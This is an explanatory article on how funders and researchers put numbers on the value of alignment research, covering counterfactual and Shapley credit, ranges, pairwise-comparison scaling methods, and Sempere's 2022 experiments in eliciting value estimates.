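# Putting numbers on the value of alignment research outputs

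## What a value estimate for a piece of alignment research measures

Alignment research is work on how to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. This definition comes from *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The work ranges from pure mathematics to experiments on language models, and it produces papers, software tools, datasets and blog posts. A value estimate is an attempt to put a number on how much good one of these outputs did, or how much good a grant to produce one will do.

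Funders have a practical reason to want such numbers. The first round of UK AISI's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications, of which 101 went on to full proposals and 60 won funding. The programme has £27 million in total. Coefficient Giving, the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety, was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and most older sources use that name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest compiled largely from public information, puts its AI safety giving at about $400 million in 2025, with 226 grants listed, and projects about $1 billion for 2026.

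A company that keeps picking bad projects eventually runs out of money. A foundation gets no such signal, as Coefficient Giving points out, and philanthropy has no common measure like profit. Its staff find that estimating expected impact, even roughly, sharpens their sense of the trade-offs, although they lean more on qualitative comparison where the goal is hard to measure. Some donors would like more. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for statements of this form: $10 million to a given organisation would cut the risk of extinction from AI by 2035 by 0.01 to 0.1%. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator that publishes cost-effectiveness figures for global health charities.)

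### From output to value

The value of a piece of alignment research depends on a chain of effects. Other people use the output, for example when a laboratory runs a tool on its models, another researcher builds on a paper, or a regulator cites a report. That use changes the probability of a catastrophe, and the change is worth something, in lives or in whatever else one cares about. Each step adds uncertainty, and estimators differ a good deal in how far along the chain they go.

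The simplest method is to count the labour that goes into the research. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models that count research years, weighted for the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. It deliberately did not estimate risk reduction. Such estimates would be easier to compare across programmes, but they need strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes, whereas data can be gathered on how many researchers a programme reaches and what they go on to study. Counting research years leaves out work by politicians or lobbyists, and it doesn't measure whether a particular year of work produced anything that people used.

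The next stage an estimate can measure is use by others. The forecasting company FutureSearch did this in its 2026 case study of 18 funding proposals, *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. Its measure was whether a named outsider would take a publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work and took substantial money or effort. For Transluce, which builds tools for inspecting AI models, that meant two leading AI companies or government safety institutes documenting the tools' use in official model evaluations. Passing citations and social media attention did not count. A popular tool might not reduce the danger, and FutureSearch calls this uptake a proxy that is not the same as impact.

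Those who also estimate how much research reduces risk mostly work in basis points. A basis point is a cut of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Some use the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of such a catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, or rerun the century without a certain paper, so estimators must use judgment to get from a paper's use to its effect on risk.

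The last step converts risk into lives or into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the health economist's unit for a year lived in full health. The arithmetic is easy if only people now alive count. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, one basis point of risk is 800,000 expected lives. If future generations count too, the figure also depends on how many people will live in them and how much weight those people deserve. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy, told Trazzi that questions like these are one reason comparisons with GiveWell's charities are so hard.

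Value can also be estimated without a unit, as relative value. Nuño Sempere, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers only for statements such as "grant A is x to y times more valuable than grant B". Sempere, who was working with the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a group that builds estimation tools, credits its founder Ozzie Gooen with the argument that ratios still hold when people change their minds about the unit. If the future turns out to be ten times as large as people thought, every risk-reducing grant may become ten times as valuable while the ratios between them stay the same. However, a funder cannot tell from a ratio whether either grant was worth its cost.

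### Whose difference, and when

After choosing a unit, an evaluator must still decide what the number describes. Suppose Ana plans to build a tool, at a cost of $100,000, that detects when a language model conceals its reasoning. There is a 10% chance that AI companies adopt it, which would be worth 100 units of value. Otherwise it is worth nothing.

The tool's expected value is 10 units before the outcome is known, and its actual value afterward is either 100 or 0. A funder choosing among proposals needs the expected value, but anyone checking a funder's record sees outcomes, which can easily skew their estimate of what the expected value was. Sempere asked for after-the-fact values because working out what one should have expected from a finished grant is more complicated and is distorted by hindsight.

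Uptake and reduced risk can be far apart, as one grant shows. In August 2023 four people gave $143,000 to start a research organisation called Timaeus, through Manifund, a platform that lets individuals make grants at their own discretion. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus grew, merged with an organisation called Resolution, and earned a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest in AI safety. Manifund argues that because giving is "hits-based", a few successes can prove the value of a whole programme. That is true if the successes are large enough to outweigh the failures, but checking this requires a figure for both. The $160 million is also another funder's bet, so it is good evidence of uptake but much weaker evidence that risk has fallen.

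Now suppose that companies did adopt Ana's tool, that this did 100 units of good, and that it required both Ana and Ben, an engineer who built the tool into his company's tests. The counterfactual value of a contribution is the value of the world with it minus the value of the world without it. Ana and Ben therefore get 100 units of credit each, or 200 units in total for 100 units of good. If a third person, Carla, had an equivalent tool ready, Ana's work and Carla's would each have a counterfactual value of zero.

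The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among contributors so that the shares always add up to exactly that total. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add on arrival, taken over every possible order of arrival. Without Carla, Ana and Ben get 50 units each. With Carla, there are six possible orders. Ben's arrival adds the 100 units in four of them, Ana's in one and Carla's in one, so Ben gets about 67 units and the two toolmakers get about 17 each.

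It is debatable whether Shapley values are a better measure than counterfactual value. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that they are, using an example from Rohin Shah. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund one project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both go by counterfactual value, they choose the joint project because each can claim all 15 units, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each gets credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so they fund the separate ones. But suppose Bob has already paid irrevocably into the joint project. Alice's money would now add 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere, but if she followed a simple Shapley calculation she would still fund the separate project, and the world would be worse off. Counterfactual value seems right for a funder whose partners' choices are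 fixed, while Shapley values suit funders who are still coordinating or who want to divide credit afterwards.

Shapley values also depend on who is listed as a contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends out vaccination reminders alongside a state vaccination programme, and its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20 when the government is counted as ten necessary bodies instead of one. A research paper has the same problem, because its authors, their employer, the funder and the people whose code they used could each be listed. Each added contributor doubles the number of combinations to evaluate. By the time of the grants experiment, Sempere was asking for counterfactual values instead, because estimating the Shapley value "is a headache".

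The value of Ana's project differs from the value of the grant that paid for it. Before she starts, the project is worth 10 units in expectation. A foundation gives her the $100,000, but there was an 80% chance that another funder would have done so. The grant secures the tool only in the other 20% of cases, which is worth 2 units. In the 80%, it frees the second funder's money. If that money goes to something worth 4 units, this adds 3.2, so the grant is worth 5.2 units. This calculation leaves out what the foundation might have done with its own $100,000, as Sempere meant participants to do. An early grant can also have the opposite effect on other funders, drawing in money that they would have spent on something worse.

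Timaeus, which was raising another $589,000 by the summer of 2026, also illustrates this. In *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, FutureSearch put the chance that two unaffiliated groups would use or extend Timaeus's methods by the end of 2028 at 46% if the donor gave nothing and 49% if the donor gave the full sum, a difference of three percentage points. FutureSearch reasoned that large institutional funding had heavily diluted the effect of any further small grant.

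Evaluators who skip these choices may end up answering different questions. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) had six people from the effective altruism (EA) community compare 15 pieces of research, and some participants were unsure what "value" meant. Sempere resolved to have participants settle on counterfactual, Shapley or total value next time.

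### Ranges and heavy tails

Most of these quantities are uncertain by a multiplicative factor, so estimators write a range such as "1 to 10" rather than "ten, give or take two". The range is usually a 90% interval, meaning the estimator thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. In Sempere's notation, the range stands for a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is as many times larger than the bottom of the range as it is smaller than the top, which makes it about 3.2 here. There is a 5% chance of a value below 1 and a 5% chance of one above 10.

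In wide ranges of this kind, the mean can be far above the median. For "1 to 1,000" the median is about 32, but the mean is about 287, and roughly two thirds of that mean comes from the 5% of cases above 1,000. Since expected value is a mean, a small change to the top of the range can change the estimate several-fold without altering what seems most likely to happen.

Value may be similarly lopsided across outputs, with a few holding most of the total (a heavy tail). Many of the researchers in the grants experiment assigned most of the value to a single grant. Linch Zhang, who took part in the experiment on research works, commented to Sempere that the impact of research is very heavy-tailed and depends on whether quite specific things happen, such as one funder making a better decision because of one report. In the same discussion, Hauke Hillebrandt pointed to an essay that argues the differences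 are much smaller, and that charities in a given field probably differ by less than a factor of about five.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because the essay is about expected cost-effectiveness. A hundred projects might have nearly equal prospects at the start and very unequal results at the end, like lottery tickets. So a heavy tail in the results does not show that anyone could have picked the winners in advance. The distinction between expected and actual value also affects the width of the ranges. Sempere thought the intervals in the grants experiment, which often spanned only a factor of ten, were too narrow. One possible reason is that some participants gave expected values while others gave actual ones.

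### From reviews to numbers

Before donors had any of these figures, they could consult written assessments. The *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison* began a yearly series by a writer known as Larks, who read the papers that AI safety organisations had produced and compared each organisation's output with its budget. Larks discussed the merits of individual papers and ended with a personal decision about where to donate. Trazzi notes that the reviews contained no concrete measures of impact. They stopped in 2021, and a later survey of the field, the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, is not mainly meant to direct donations.

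The numerical attempts began around the time the reviews ended. Sempere built some cost-effectiveness models in 2021, then ran the two comparison experiments. The Center for AI Safety's research-year models followed, other people estimated microdooms per dollar, and by 2026 FutureSearch was using an automated forecaster. The literature remained small. When Michael Dickens answered Trazzi in September 2025, the only public estimates he could think of for AI safety charities were the 2021 models. He expected any such estimate to depend heavily on made-up inputs that readers would dispute, but he still thought people should make more of them.

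Of these methods, comparing outputs with one another requires the least theory from the evaluator. Moss (2022) explains in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* that this is because asking how much better A is than B is more concrete than asking what A is worth.

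## How pairwise comparisons become a scale of value

An answer such as "A is 20 times as valuable as B" compares only two items. To value a whole list, an evaluator has to combine many such answers, and people's answers are rarely consistent. Someone might say that A is worth 20 times as much as B, B 20 times as much as C, and A only 50 times as much as C, although the first two answers imply 400. Anyone building a scale has to choose which pairs to ask about and how to resolve conflicts like this one.

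### The utility function extractor

QURI built a web app called the "utility function extractor". A utility function assigns each option a number for its value. The app shows the user two items at a time and records the user's estimate of how many times as valuable one is as the other. Comparing every pair among the 15 research works in Sempere's experiment would have taken 105 questions. The app needs fewer because it picks the pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm.

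Merge sort splits a list until each piece holds one item, then joins the pieces two at a time. To join two sorted pieces, the user compares only the lowest remaining item in each. The lesser one moves to the new list, and the process repeats. Sorting fifteen items takes at most 45 questions. Gavin Leech, one of the participants, answered 36, according to Moss.

Sorting rules out circular preferences, because the app never shows a pair whose order already follows from earlier answers, but the sizes of the preferences can still conflict. In the example above, the user might compare B with C, then A with C (the lower of B and C), and then A with B. The app records all three answers, which conflict by a factor of eight.

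Next, one item, the reference, gets a value of exactly 1. Sempere chose a paper on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops working once people optimise for it, because its value seemed to lie near the middle of the list. Every other item's value is calculated from the chains of answers that connect it to the reference. Only monotonic chains count, meaning those that move only up or only down the ranking.

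Multiplying the ratios along a path gives one estimate. In Sempere's worked example, one path has ratios of 3, 2 and 10, which values the item at 60. Another has ratios of 5 and 4, which values it at 20, and a direct comparison with the reference gives 25. The extractor takes the geometric mean of these estimates, the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, which is about 31. A geometric mean is an ordinary average taken on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out.

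With C as the reference, the three inconsistent answers give two monotonic paths for A. One puts its value at 400 and the other at 50, and their geometric mean is about 141. B has only its direct comparison, which gives 20, because the path through A rises in value before it falls. The values of A, B and C are therefore about 141, 20 and 1.

This depends on the choice of reference. If B is the reference, the only monotonic paths are the direct ones, A comes out at 400 times C, and the user's answer of 50 has no effect. A version of QURI's code deals with this by taking each item as the reference in turn and averaging the results. Overlap between paths is another problem. When several paths share an answer, the geometric mean counts it several times, as if it were new evidence each time. *Utility Tools*, the software package for processing the extractor's output, comes with a warning that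 some items have many more paths than others.

### Least squares on a log scale

In a comment to Sempere, Ryan Carey suggested instead giving each paper a position on a log scale, treating each answer as an estimate of the gap between two positions, and choosing the positions that minimize the mean squared error in the gaps.

Moss turned this into a regression model. Each person has a true subjective value η for every item, and each ratio they report is the true ratio multiplied by some noise:

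reported ratio of i to j = (ηᵢ / ηⱼ) × e^(σε)

Here ε is a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets how large the errors are. Taking logarithms, and writing β for the logarithm of η, gives

log of the reported ratio = βᵢ − βⱼ + σε

which is an ordinary linear regression once the reference item's β is set to zero.

The three-item example is small enough to solve by hand. In base-10 logarithms, a ratio of 20 is a gap of 1.30 and a ratio of 50 is a gap of 1.70. With C at zero, the positions a and b of the other two items should minimise

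(a − b − 1.30)² + (b − 1.30)² + (a − 1.70)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 3 and 2b − a = 0, so a = 2 and b = 1. A is worth 100, B is worth 10 and C is worth 1.

| Ratio | User's answer | Extractor, with C as reference | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 20 | 7.1 | 10 |
| B to C | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| A to C | 50 | 141 | 100 |

Least squares misses every answer by a factor of two. The extractor matches the comparison of B with C exactly and misses the others by a factor of 2.8. There is no evidence in the data that this comparison was the reliable one, so spreading the error evenly seems more reasonable. The least-squares ratios also stay the same whichever item is the reference.

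The methods also weight chains of answers differently. A chain of two answers contains two errors, so least squares gives it half the weight of a direct answer, while the extractor weights both equally. If the paths in Sempere's example share no answers, least squares weights the estimates of 25, 20 and 60 in the proportions 6, 3 and 2, which gives the item a value of about 28 instead of the extractor's 31.

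Even so, they are closely related. Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, proved that the least-squares solution is a geometric mean taken over all "spanning trees". A spanning tree is a set of answers that links every item without forming a loop, so it always gives a consistent scale. The example has three, one for each answer that could be left out. They put A at 400, 50 and 50, and B at 20, 20 and 2.5, so the geometric means are 100 for A and 10 for B. With 15 items and every pair compared, there would be about two quadrillion trees, so in practice people solve the least-squares equations instead.

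Regression also allows more freedom in choosing the questions. Moss shows that it works as long as the answers connect all the items, directly or through others. If nobody compares one group of items with the rest, that group's values could all be multiplied by a thousand without contradicting any answer. Loops and repeated questions do no harm, so the regression doesn't require merge sort, although merge sort does reduce the number of questions.

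The size of σ measures how inconsistent a person is. In the example it is 1.2, so a typical answer is off by a factor of about 3.3. (This is more than the factor of two in the table because the positions of A and B were fitted to the same three answers.) Moss advises people not to try to be consistent, because working out each answer from earlier ones makes the ratings depend on the order of the questions. A few answers that are far off can distort the fit, because squaring gives large errors so much weight. Moss therefore recommends robust regression, which limits the influence of such answers.

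Sempere combined several people's scales by taking their geometric mean. Moss instead fits a single model to everyone's answers. The model assumes that each person's values scatter around a shared set of values, and that each answer scatters around that person's own values. This lets it separate disagreement between people from noise in one person's answers.

### What better-or-worse answers leave out

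In most research on paired comparisons, people answer the easier question of which of two things is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people are more consistent when they compare things than when they judge one alone. *Comparative judgement in education research* (2023), a review of ways to score students' work, illustrates this with weight. People's guesses about how much a single object weighs vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier.

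In Thurstone's model, an item's score varies from one judgement to the next along a bell curve. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the chance that item i beats item j as

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where μ is an item's average score, σ is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses a logistic curve instead. In the form set out in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), each item has a strength α, and i beats j with probability αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ). A computer then searches for the scores that make the judges' actual choices most likely.

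The ratio of two items' strengths is the odds that a judge will prefer one to the other, not the ratio of their values. In one of the education review's invented examples, student A's essay has a 91% chance of beating student B's, so A's strength is about ten times B's, but that doesn't mean A's essay is ten times as good.

In research, too, better-or-worse judgments measure gaps in value only relative to the size of the judges' random errors. Suppose paper A is 1.25 times as valuable as paper B, and the judges' errors in comparing them are typically also a factor of 1.25. A will win about 84% of the time. It will also win about 84% of the time if it is ten times as valuable and the errors are typically a factor of ten. A funder deciding whether A was worth five times B's budget needs the actual ratio. If a single judge never contradicts themselves, their choices show no random error to measure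 the gaps against, so they yield only a ranking.

Comparisons are less informative when the items differ greatly in value. By the education review's formula for standard errors, a comparison with a 53% chance of going one way adds about three times as much precision as one with a 91% chance. If values differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, the outcomes of most comparisons will be nearly certain and will reveal little about how large the gaps are. The review's rule of thumb is ten comparisons per item, usually shared among several judges. That would be 150 comparisons for Sempere's list, compared with a maximum of 45 per person with the extractor.

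But ratio questions are harder to answer, and numerical answers can be noisy. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave a number for every item, while others only picked the larger of two. When estimating distances between cities, the workers who gave numbers put 46% of pairs in the wrong order and took a median of 305 seconds, compared with 17% and 84 seconds for those who picked the larger. Direct comparison was faster and less noisy in all seven tasks. However, each comparison carries less information, and a later analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), found that which approach is better depends on how noisy each is, not on the number of items or answers.

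These experiments don't settle the question for research evaluation, because the workers scored items one at a time, whereas the extractor's users give ratios, which are both numerical and comparative. A useful follow-up would be the same test with ratio questions about quantities whose known true values span several orders of magnitude.

Deep Funding, a scheme for dividing money among the open-source projects that the Ethereum blockchain relies on, combines the two kinds of question. *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes how jurors saw two projects, picked the more valuable one and estimated how many times more valuable it was. The first phase gathered about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors in roughly nine months, or about 14 each. In a related contest, described in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, entrants proposed weights for 98 projects, and the organisers scored these against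 the jurors' ratios. The scoring rule squares small errors on the log scale but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of extreme answers, as Moss recommends.

### Ranges, trees and shares

After the experiment on research works, Sempere changed the extractor to accept ranges. Suppose a user says that A is 1 to 10 times as valuable as B, and B is 1 to 10 times as valuable as C. If the errors are independent, A is about 2 to 51 times as valuable as C. Multiplying the endpoints would give 1 to 100, which is too wide because both ratios are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction.

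Ranges also show which answers deserve more weight, and Moss proposes a weighted regression in which narrow ranges count for more. But Moss doubts that ranges are worth the extra effort, because the scatter among a person's answers already indicates how uncertain they are. That seems only partly right, since someone could consistently say that one research agenda is worth 50 times another while having almost no idea whether it is, and only a range would reveal this.

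For the grants experiment, Sempere also had participants fill in a "hierarchical tree". They compared each grant with a reference grant in its own category, then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. The top of the tree expressed that year of work as a percentage reduction in existential risk, which one participant put at 0.03%. If a reference grant was worth half a year of Christiano's work, a grant worth twice as much as the reference would also be worth a 0.03% reduction. Most of the comparisons are between similar things, and anyone who rejects the 0.03% can replace it without changing the other comparisons.

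A tree has no loops, so its answers can never contradict one another, which means it lacks the consistency check that the extractor provides. If a participant overrates a reference grant by a factor of ten, the estimated value of every grant in that category rises by the same factor, and no one can detect the mistake from the answers. One participant also found the tree painful to fill in.

For their final estimates, participants divided roughly 100 units of value among the grants, which some found easier than pairwise comparison. On this scale, the values of 100, 10 and 1 from the earlier example become about 90, 9 and 1. Because everyone's units add up to the same total, a person with an odd view of one reference item doesn't shift the whole scale. The method is weakest for small items, where writing 1 instead of 0.5 doubles a grant's estimated value but barely changes the other grants'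 values. Shares also depend on what else is on the list, since adding one outstanding grant shrinks every other grant's share.

### Why negative values break the scale

Some research may do harm, for instance by speeding up dangerous capabilities, and ratios work poorly when values can be negative. If one estimate of a grant's value is 10 and another is −10, their geometric mean is the square root of −100, which is not a real number. Two negative estimates are arguably worse, because their geometric mean is positive. For −4 and −9, it is the square root of 36, or +6. A single estimate of zero makes the mean zero, whatever the other estimates are.

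Regression on the logarithm of value can't handle negative values, because negative numbers have no real logarithm, and a lognormal range covers only positive values. Asking how many times more valuable one output is than another also becomes confusing. If A is worth −10 and B is worth −5, A is "twice as valuable" as B even though it is worse.

Sempere had not allowed for negative estimates in planning the grants experiment, and they disrupted the aggregation. The remedy was to pool whole distributions instead of averaging their means. If one distribution centres on 10 and another on −10, pooling them with equal weight gives a mean of zero but still shows the split between benefit and harm. This takes more computing, and the result can no longer be expressed as a simple multiple of another item's value. Dividing 100 units among the grants is simpler, because a harmful grant can receive −5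 units while the total remains 100.

### Ratios as a way to store results

Sempere distinguishes between using relative values to ask questions and using them to report the answers. An evaluator could estimate each project's effect on risk with a detailed model, without asking anyone for a ratio, and still publish the results as ratios.

QURI's proposal for such a format is the relative value function, a small computer program that takes the names of two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. Its main advantage over a list in a single unit is that it keeps track of uncertainty that items share. Suppose two papers belong to the same research agenda, and nobody knows whether the agenda matters. The smaller paper is worth between 0.01 and 100 microdooms, and the larger is worth exactly twice as much, whatever the agenda turns out to be worth. A list would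 show 0.01 to 100 for one and 0.02 to 200 for the other. A reader who treated these ranges as independent would conclude that the larger paper had only a 57% chance of being better, and that the ratio could be anything from about 0.003 to 1,350. A relative value function calculates both values from the same estimate of the agenda's value and returns a ratio of 2.

It also shows more precisely when a ratio stays the same after a change of unit. The ratio between these two papers is 2 whether the unit is microdooms or QALYs, and two people who disagree completely about the agenda can still agree on that ratio. Ratios between unlike things are less stable. If an evaluator starts to count future generations as well as people now alive, research on preventing extinction gains far more value than research on preventing fraud with AI, so the ratio between them changes. Sempere claims only that relative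 values would "perhaps" be more stable.

Some readers of QURI's proposal objected that a consistent table of ratios contains nothing new, since any single column is enough to work out the rest. This is correct for exact numbers. If A, B and C are worth 100, 10 and 1, those three values determine every ratio among them. With uncertain values, the column is enough only if it comes with all the correlations between items, and QURI replied that people who make such lists almost never record them. The dispute is therefore about how to record the correlations. As one reader pointed out, the hard part is estimating them, which someone still has to do.

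By the end of the grants experiment, Sempere thought the format might still be promising, even if quick questions about ratios were less so. For important decisions, Sempere had come to prefer explicit models of how a project would achieve its effect, because other people can inspect and challenge each step.

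## How far evaluators disagree with each other and with themselves

An extractor or a regression will produce a scale from any set of answers, including guesses. Two ways to check the answers are to see whether people who know the field agree with each other and whether one person gives the same answer by different methods. Sempere's two 2022 experiments allow both checks, but they are more than four years old and each had only six participants. At least four people took part in both. The participants were people whose judgment Sempere already trusted, including friends and colleagues, so a random sample of evaluators would probably disagree more.

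### Fifteen documents

In March 2022, Sempere had Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen compare 15 documents in the extractor app. Each participant spent one to two hours on the task. The documents ranged from a forum comment about setting up a charity to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory. They also included the books *Superintelligence* and *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a database of organisations and a stub of a wiki page. Only a few were about AI, so the experiment tests how people value research in general more than how they value alignment research.

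Sempere had hoped to use the group's combined estimates as a unit of research value. Forecasters could then have predicted how valuable the group would find a new project, and funders could have paid for it accordingly. After seeing the results, Sempere wanted to find better ways to elicit estimates first.

The six participants ranked the documents in much the same order. Zhang thought a forum question about low-information priors was quite valuable, while Yagudin thought it was worth very little. Zhang had written the question, which might suggest favouritism, but he also rated another of his own posts lower than most of the group did. Moorhouse valued the database more than the others did, and the group disagreed considerably about *Reversals in Psychology*.

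They agreed much less about the sizes of the gaps. From the least to the most valuable document, Moorhouse's scale spans 5.1 orders of magnitude and Leech's spans 12.6, while the group's average is 7.6. The top document is worth about 130,000 times as much as the bottom one to Moorhouse, and about four trillion times as much to Leech. The average step from one document to the next is a factor of 2.3 for Moorhouse and almost 8 for Leech. This difference matters for funding even if both people agree on the order. Suppose a project ranks two places below the best one and costs a tenth as much. At those average steps, it is better value for money than the best project on Moorhouse's scale, but worse on Leech's.

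Participants also contradicted themselves. Yagudin valued document M at twice L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J, which makes M worth 400 times as much as J. Comparing M and J directly in the app, Yagudin put the ratio at 33. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but the ratio between one pair of documents was 10 by one route through the comparisons and 50,000 (10,000 × 1 × 5) by another.

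Moss later estimated how far off each person's typical answer was. For five of the six, the factor was between 2.4 and 2.8, and for Leech it was about 9. Leech's figure falls to 2.4 without four outlying answers. Removing anyone's worst answers will make them look more consistent, but such a large fall suggests a few slips rather than general confusion. The gap between Leech's top and bottom documents also depends on the method of calculation. It is roughly nine orders of magnitude in Moss's regression and 12.6 in Sempere's calculation from the same answers.

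Sempere found the comparisons less consistent than hoped, but Moss was "impressed by the level of agreement". Moss used Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 when raters give identical values and falls when they differ in order, level or spread. Moss calculated it on the logarithms of the values and got 0.70 for the whole group. For pairs of participants, it ranged from 0.40 (Moorhouse and Leech) to 0.91 (Leech and Yagudin).

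Both reactions make sense, because the coefficient measures disagreement relative to how much the items differ. Suppose the values on the list have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a little less than Leech's. With a concordance of 0.70, about 30% of the variance comes from disagreement, so a typical rater differs from the shared value by a factor of about 12. That is small compared with the gap between a forum comment and Shannon, but funders usually choose between projects that are much more alike. If the shared values had a standard deviation of only half an order of magnitude, and people disagreed as much as before, the concordance would be about 0.17. People probably disagree less about similar things, so 0.17 may be too low, but 0.70 is surely too high for funding decisions.

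Zhang's more basic objection was that he had very little intuition for the difference a piece of research had made unless he had thought about it deeply. To value Shannon's paper, for instance, one would want to know whether the theory's early arrival made dangerous approaches to AI more or less likely. One hour for 15 documents allows four minutes for each. Zhang admitted that the objection might just be an excuse for bad rankings. But if it is right, even good agreement could mislead, since participants might all be rating something easier to judge, such as how famous a document is.

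Leech didn't find the wide spans surprising. Replying to Hillebrandt, who had raised the argument that charities differ by much less, Leech compared the wiki stub with *Superintelligence*. Leech estimated that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue more than 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these factors gives a difference of 11 orders of magnitude. This makes a wide span plausible, but each factor is a guess, and multiplying them assumes that value is proportional to all three. If value rose only with the square root of readership, the span would shrink by two and a half orders of magnitude.

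### Nine grants, valued twice

For the second experiment, in September 2022, Sempere used the grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. The participants were Leech, Yagudin, Gooen, Sevilla, Daniel Filan and one anonymous person. Sempere's write-up refers to nine grants but lists eight, which range from $100,000 to $1,145,000. The results include the ninth, scholarship support for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. This appears to be the support for two AI researchers that Open Philanthropy put at about $159,000 over two years, which would bring the total for the nine grants to about $4.1 million.

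Participants valued every grant once with the extractor and once with the hierarchical tree, spending 20 to 40 minutes on the two together. Both methods gave 90% intervals. If both captured what a person believed, that person's two intervals for the same grant should almost always overlap. But for the five people who used both methods, 19 of the 45 pairs didn't overlap. One participant's intervals didn't overlap for one of nine grants, and another's didn't for six. Sempere was very surprised by this.

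An evaluator's answers could also conflict within one method. Sempere published 20 of Sevilla's comparisons from the extractor. Sevilla judged a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI to be worth 100 to 1,000 times as much as a grant to Ought. But he also judged a grant to AI Impacts to be worth 50 to 200 times as much as the Ought grant, and the Oxford grant 20 to 100 times as much as the AI Impacts grant. If the errors in these two ranges are independent, together they imply that the Oxford grant is worth about 1,500 to 13,000 times as much as the Ought grant, entirely above his direct estimate. Multiplying his comparisons along a longer route, from Ought through AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme to Oxford, gives a central value of about 45,000.

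Sevilla typed short reasons beside the numbers. The reason given for two of the comparisons is "At least Ought is trying", and AI Impacts gets credit for being useful in Sevilla's own research. These are sensible first impressions, but they give little basis for choosing between a factor of 100 and a factor of 1,000.

The method takes fairly little time. Sempere estimated that the experiment took 20 to 40 hours in total, including the organiser's work, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. Sempere guessed that the effective altruism movement made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that evaluating all of them this way would take between half and two full-time staff. However, the total is low because each participant spent only two to three hours on nine grants, or 13 to 20 minutes per grant, including the group discussion.

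### What an hour of discussion changed

After the first experiment, Leech suggested that participants discuss their largest differences and then rate everything again. Leech expected more consensus, because nobody can think of every relevant fact alone, but warned that discussion would help less if some people were more persuasive, more easily swayed or higher in status than others. A commenter on the same experiment pointed to research on grant evaluation in which sharing information sometimes made funding more conservative, because evaluators gave each other's criticisms more weight than each other's praise.

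In the grants experiment, participants first saw their results from the two methods and gave a best guess. About a month later, they discussed the grants for an hour, then gave new estimates by dividing about 100 units of value among the grants.

This time the ranges mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, the widest of the six ranges ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and the narrowest from 48 to 90. Another ran from −16 to 54, and the remaining three began at 20, 23 and 41 and ended above 120. All six include the values from 48 to 54, but this is weak evidence of agreement, since a range of 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost anything. One participant thought the Oxford grant might have done harm, while another was confident that it accounted for about half or more of the total value.

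It is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from the discussion, because several things changed at once. The new estimates used a different method from the extractor and the tree. Participants accidentally gave means before the discussion and medians afterwards, which can differ widely when a distribution is skewed. One participant missed the discussion and only read the notes, another had used only the extractor in the first round, and some gave 80% intervals instead of 90% ones. The data may also contain errors, as a reader noticed that one researcher's published range for the fellowship programme was 250 to 320, although that researcher's median was 35 and the scale was meant to total 100.

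Sempere considered several explanations for the convergence. Participants might have learned the same facts and drawn the same conclusions. They might have deferred to whoever knew most about each grant, which could improve the estimates, or they might have given in to social pressure. The person who only read the notes gave a range for the Oxford grant that overlapped with everyone else's, so pressure in the room can't be the whole explanation. But notes convey opinions as well as facts, so that person may still have deferred to the others. Another participant thought the convergence came from common sense and from moving points between grants, and that the pairwise comparisons had contributed nothing.

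Some of the agreement may also have existed before the discussion, because Sempere had given everyone a briefing on the grants that included some subjective judgments. Some participants complained about this but said they had paid little attention to the opinions, while others found them useful. Sempere wasn't very worried, and compared the briefing to a base rate that forecasters start from. That comparison seems too generous, because a base rate is a record of past outcomes, whereas the briefing contained one person's views, and everyone could have moved towards those views even if they were wrong.

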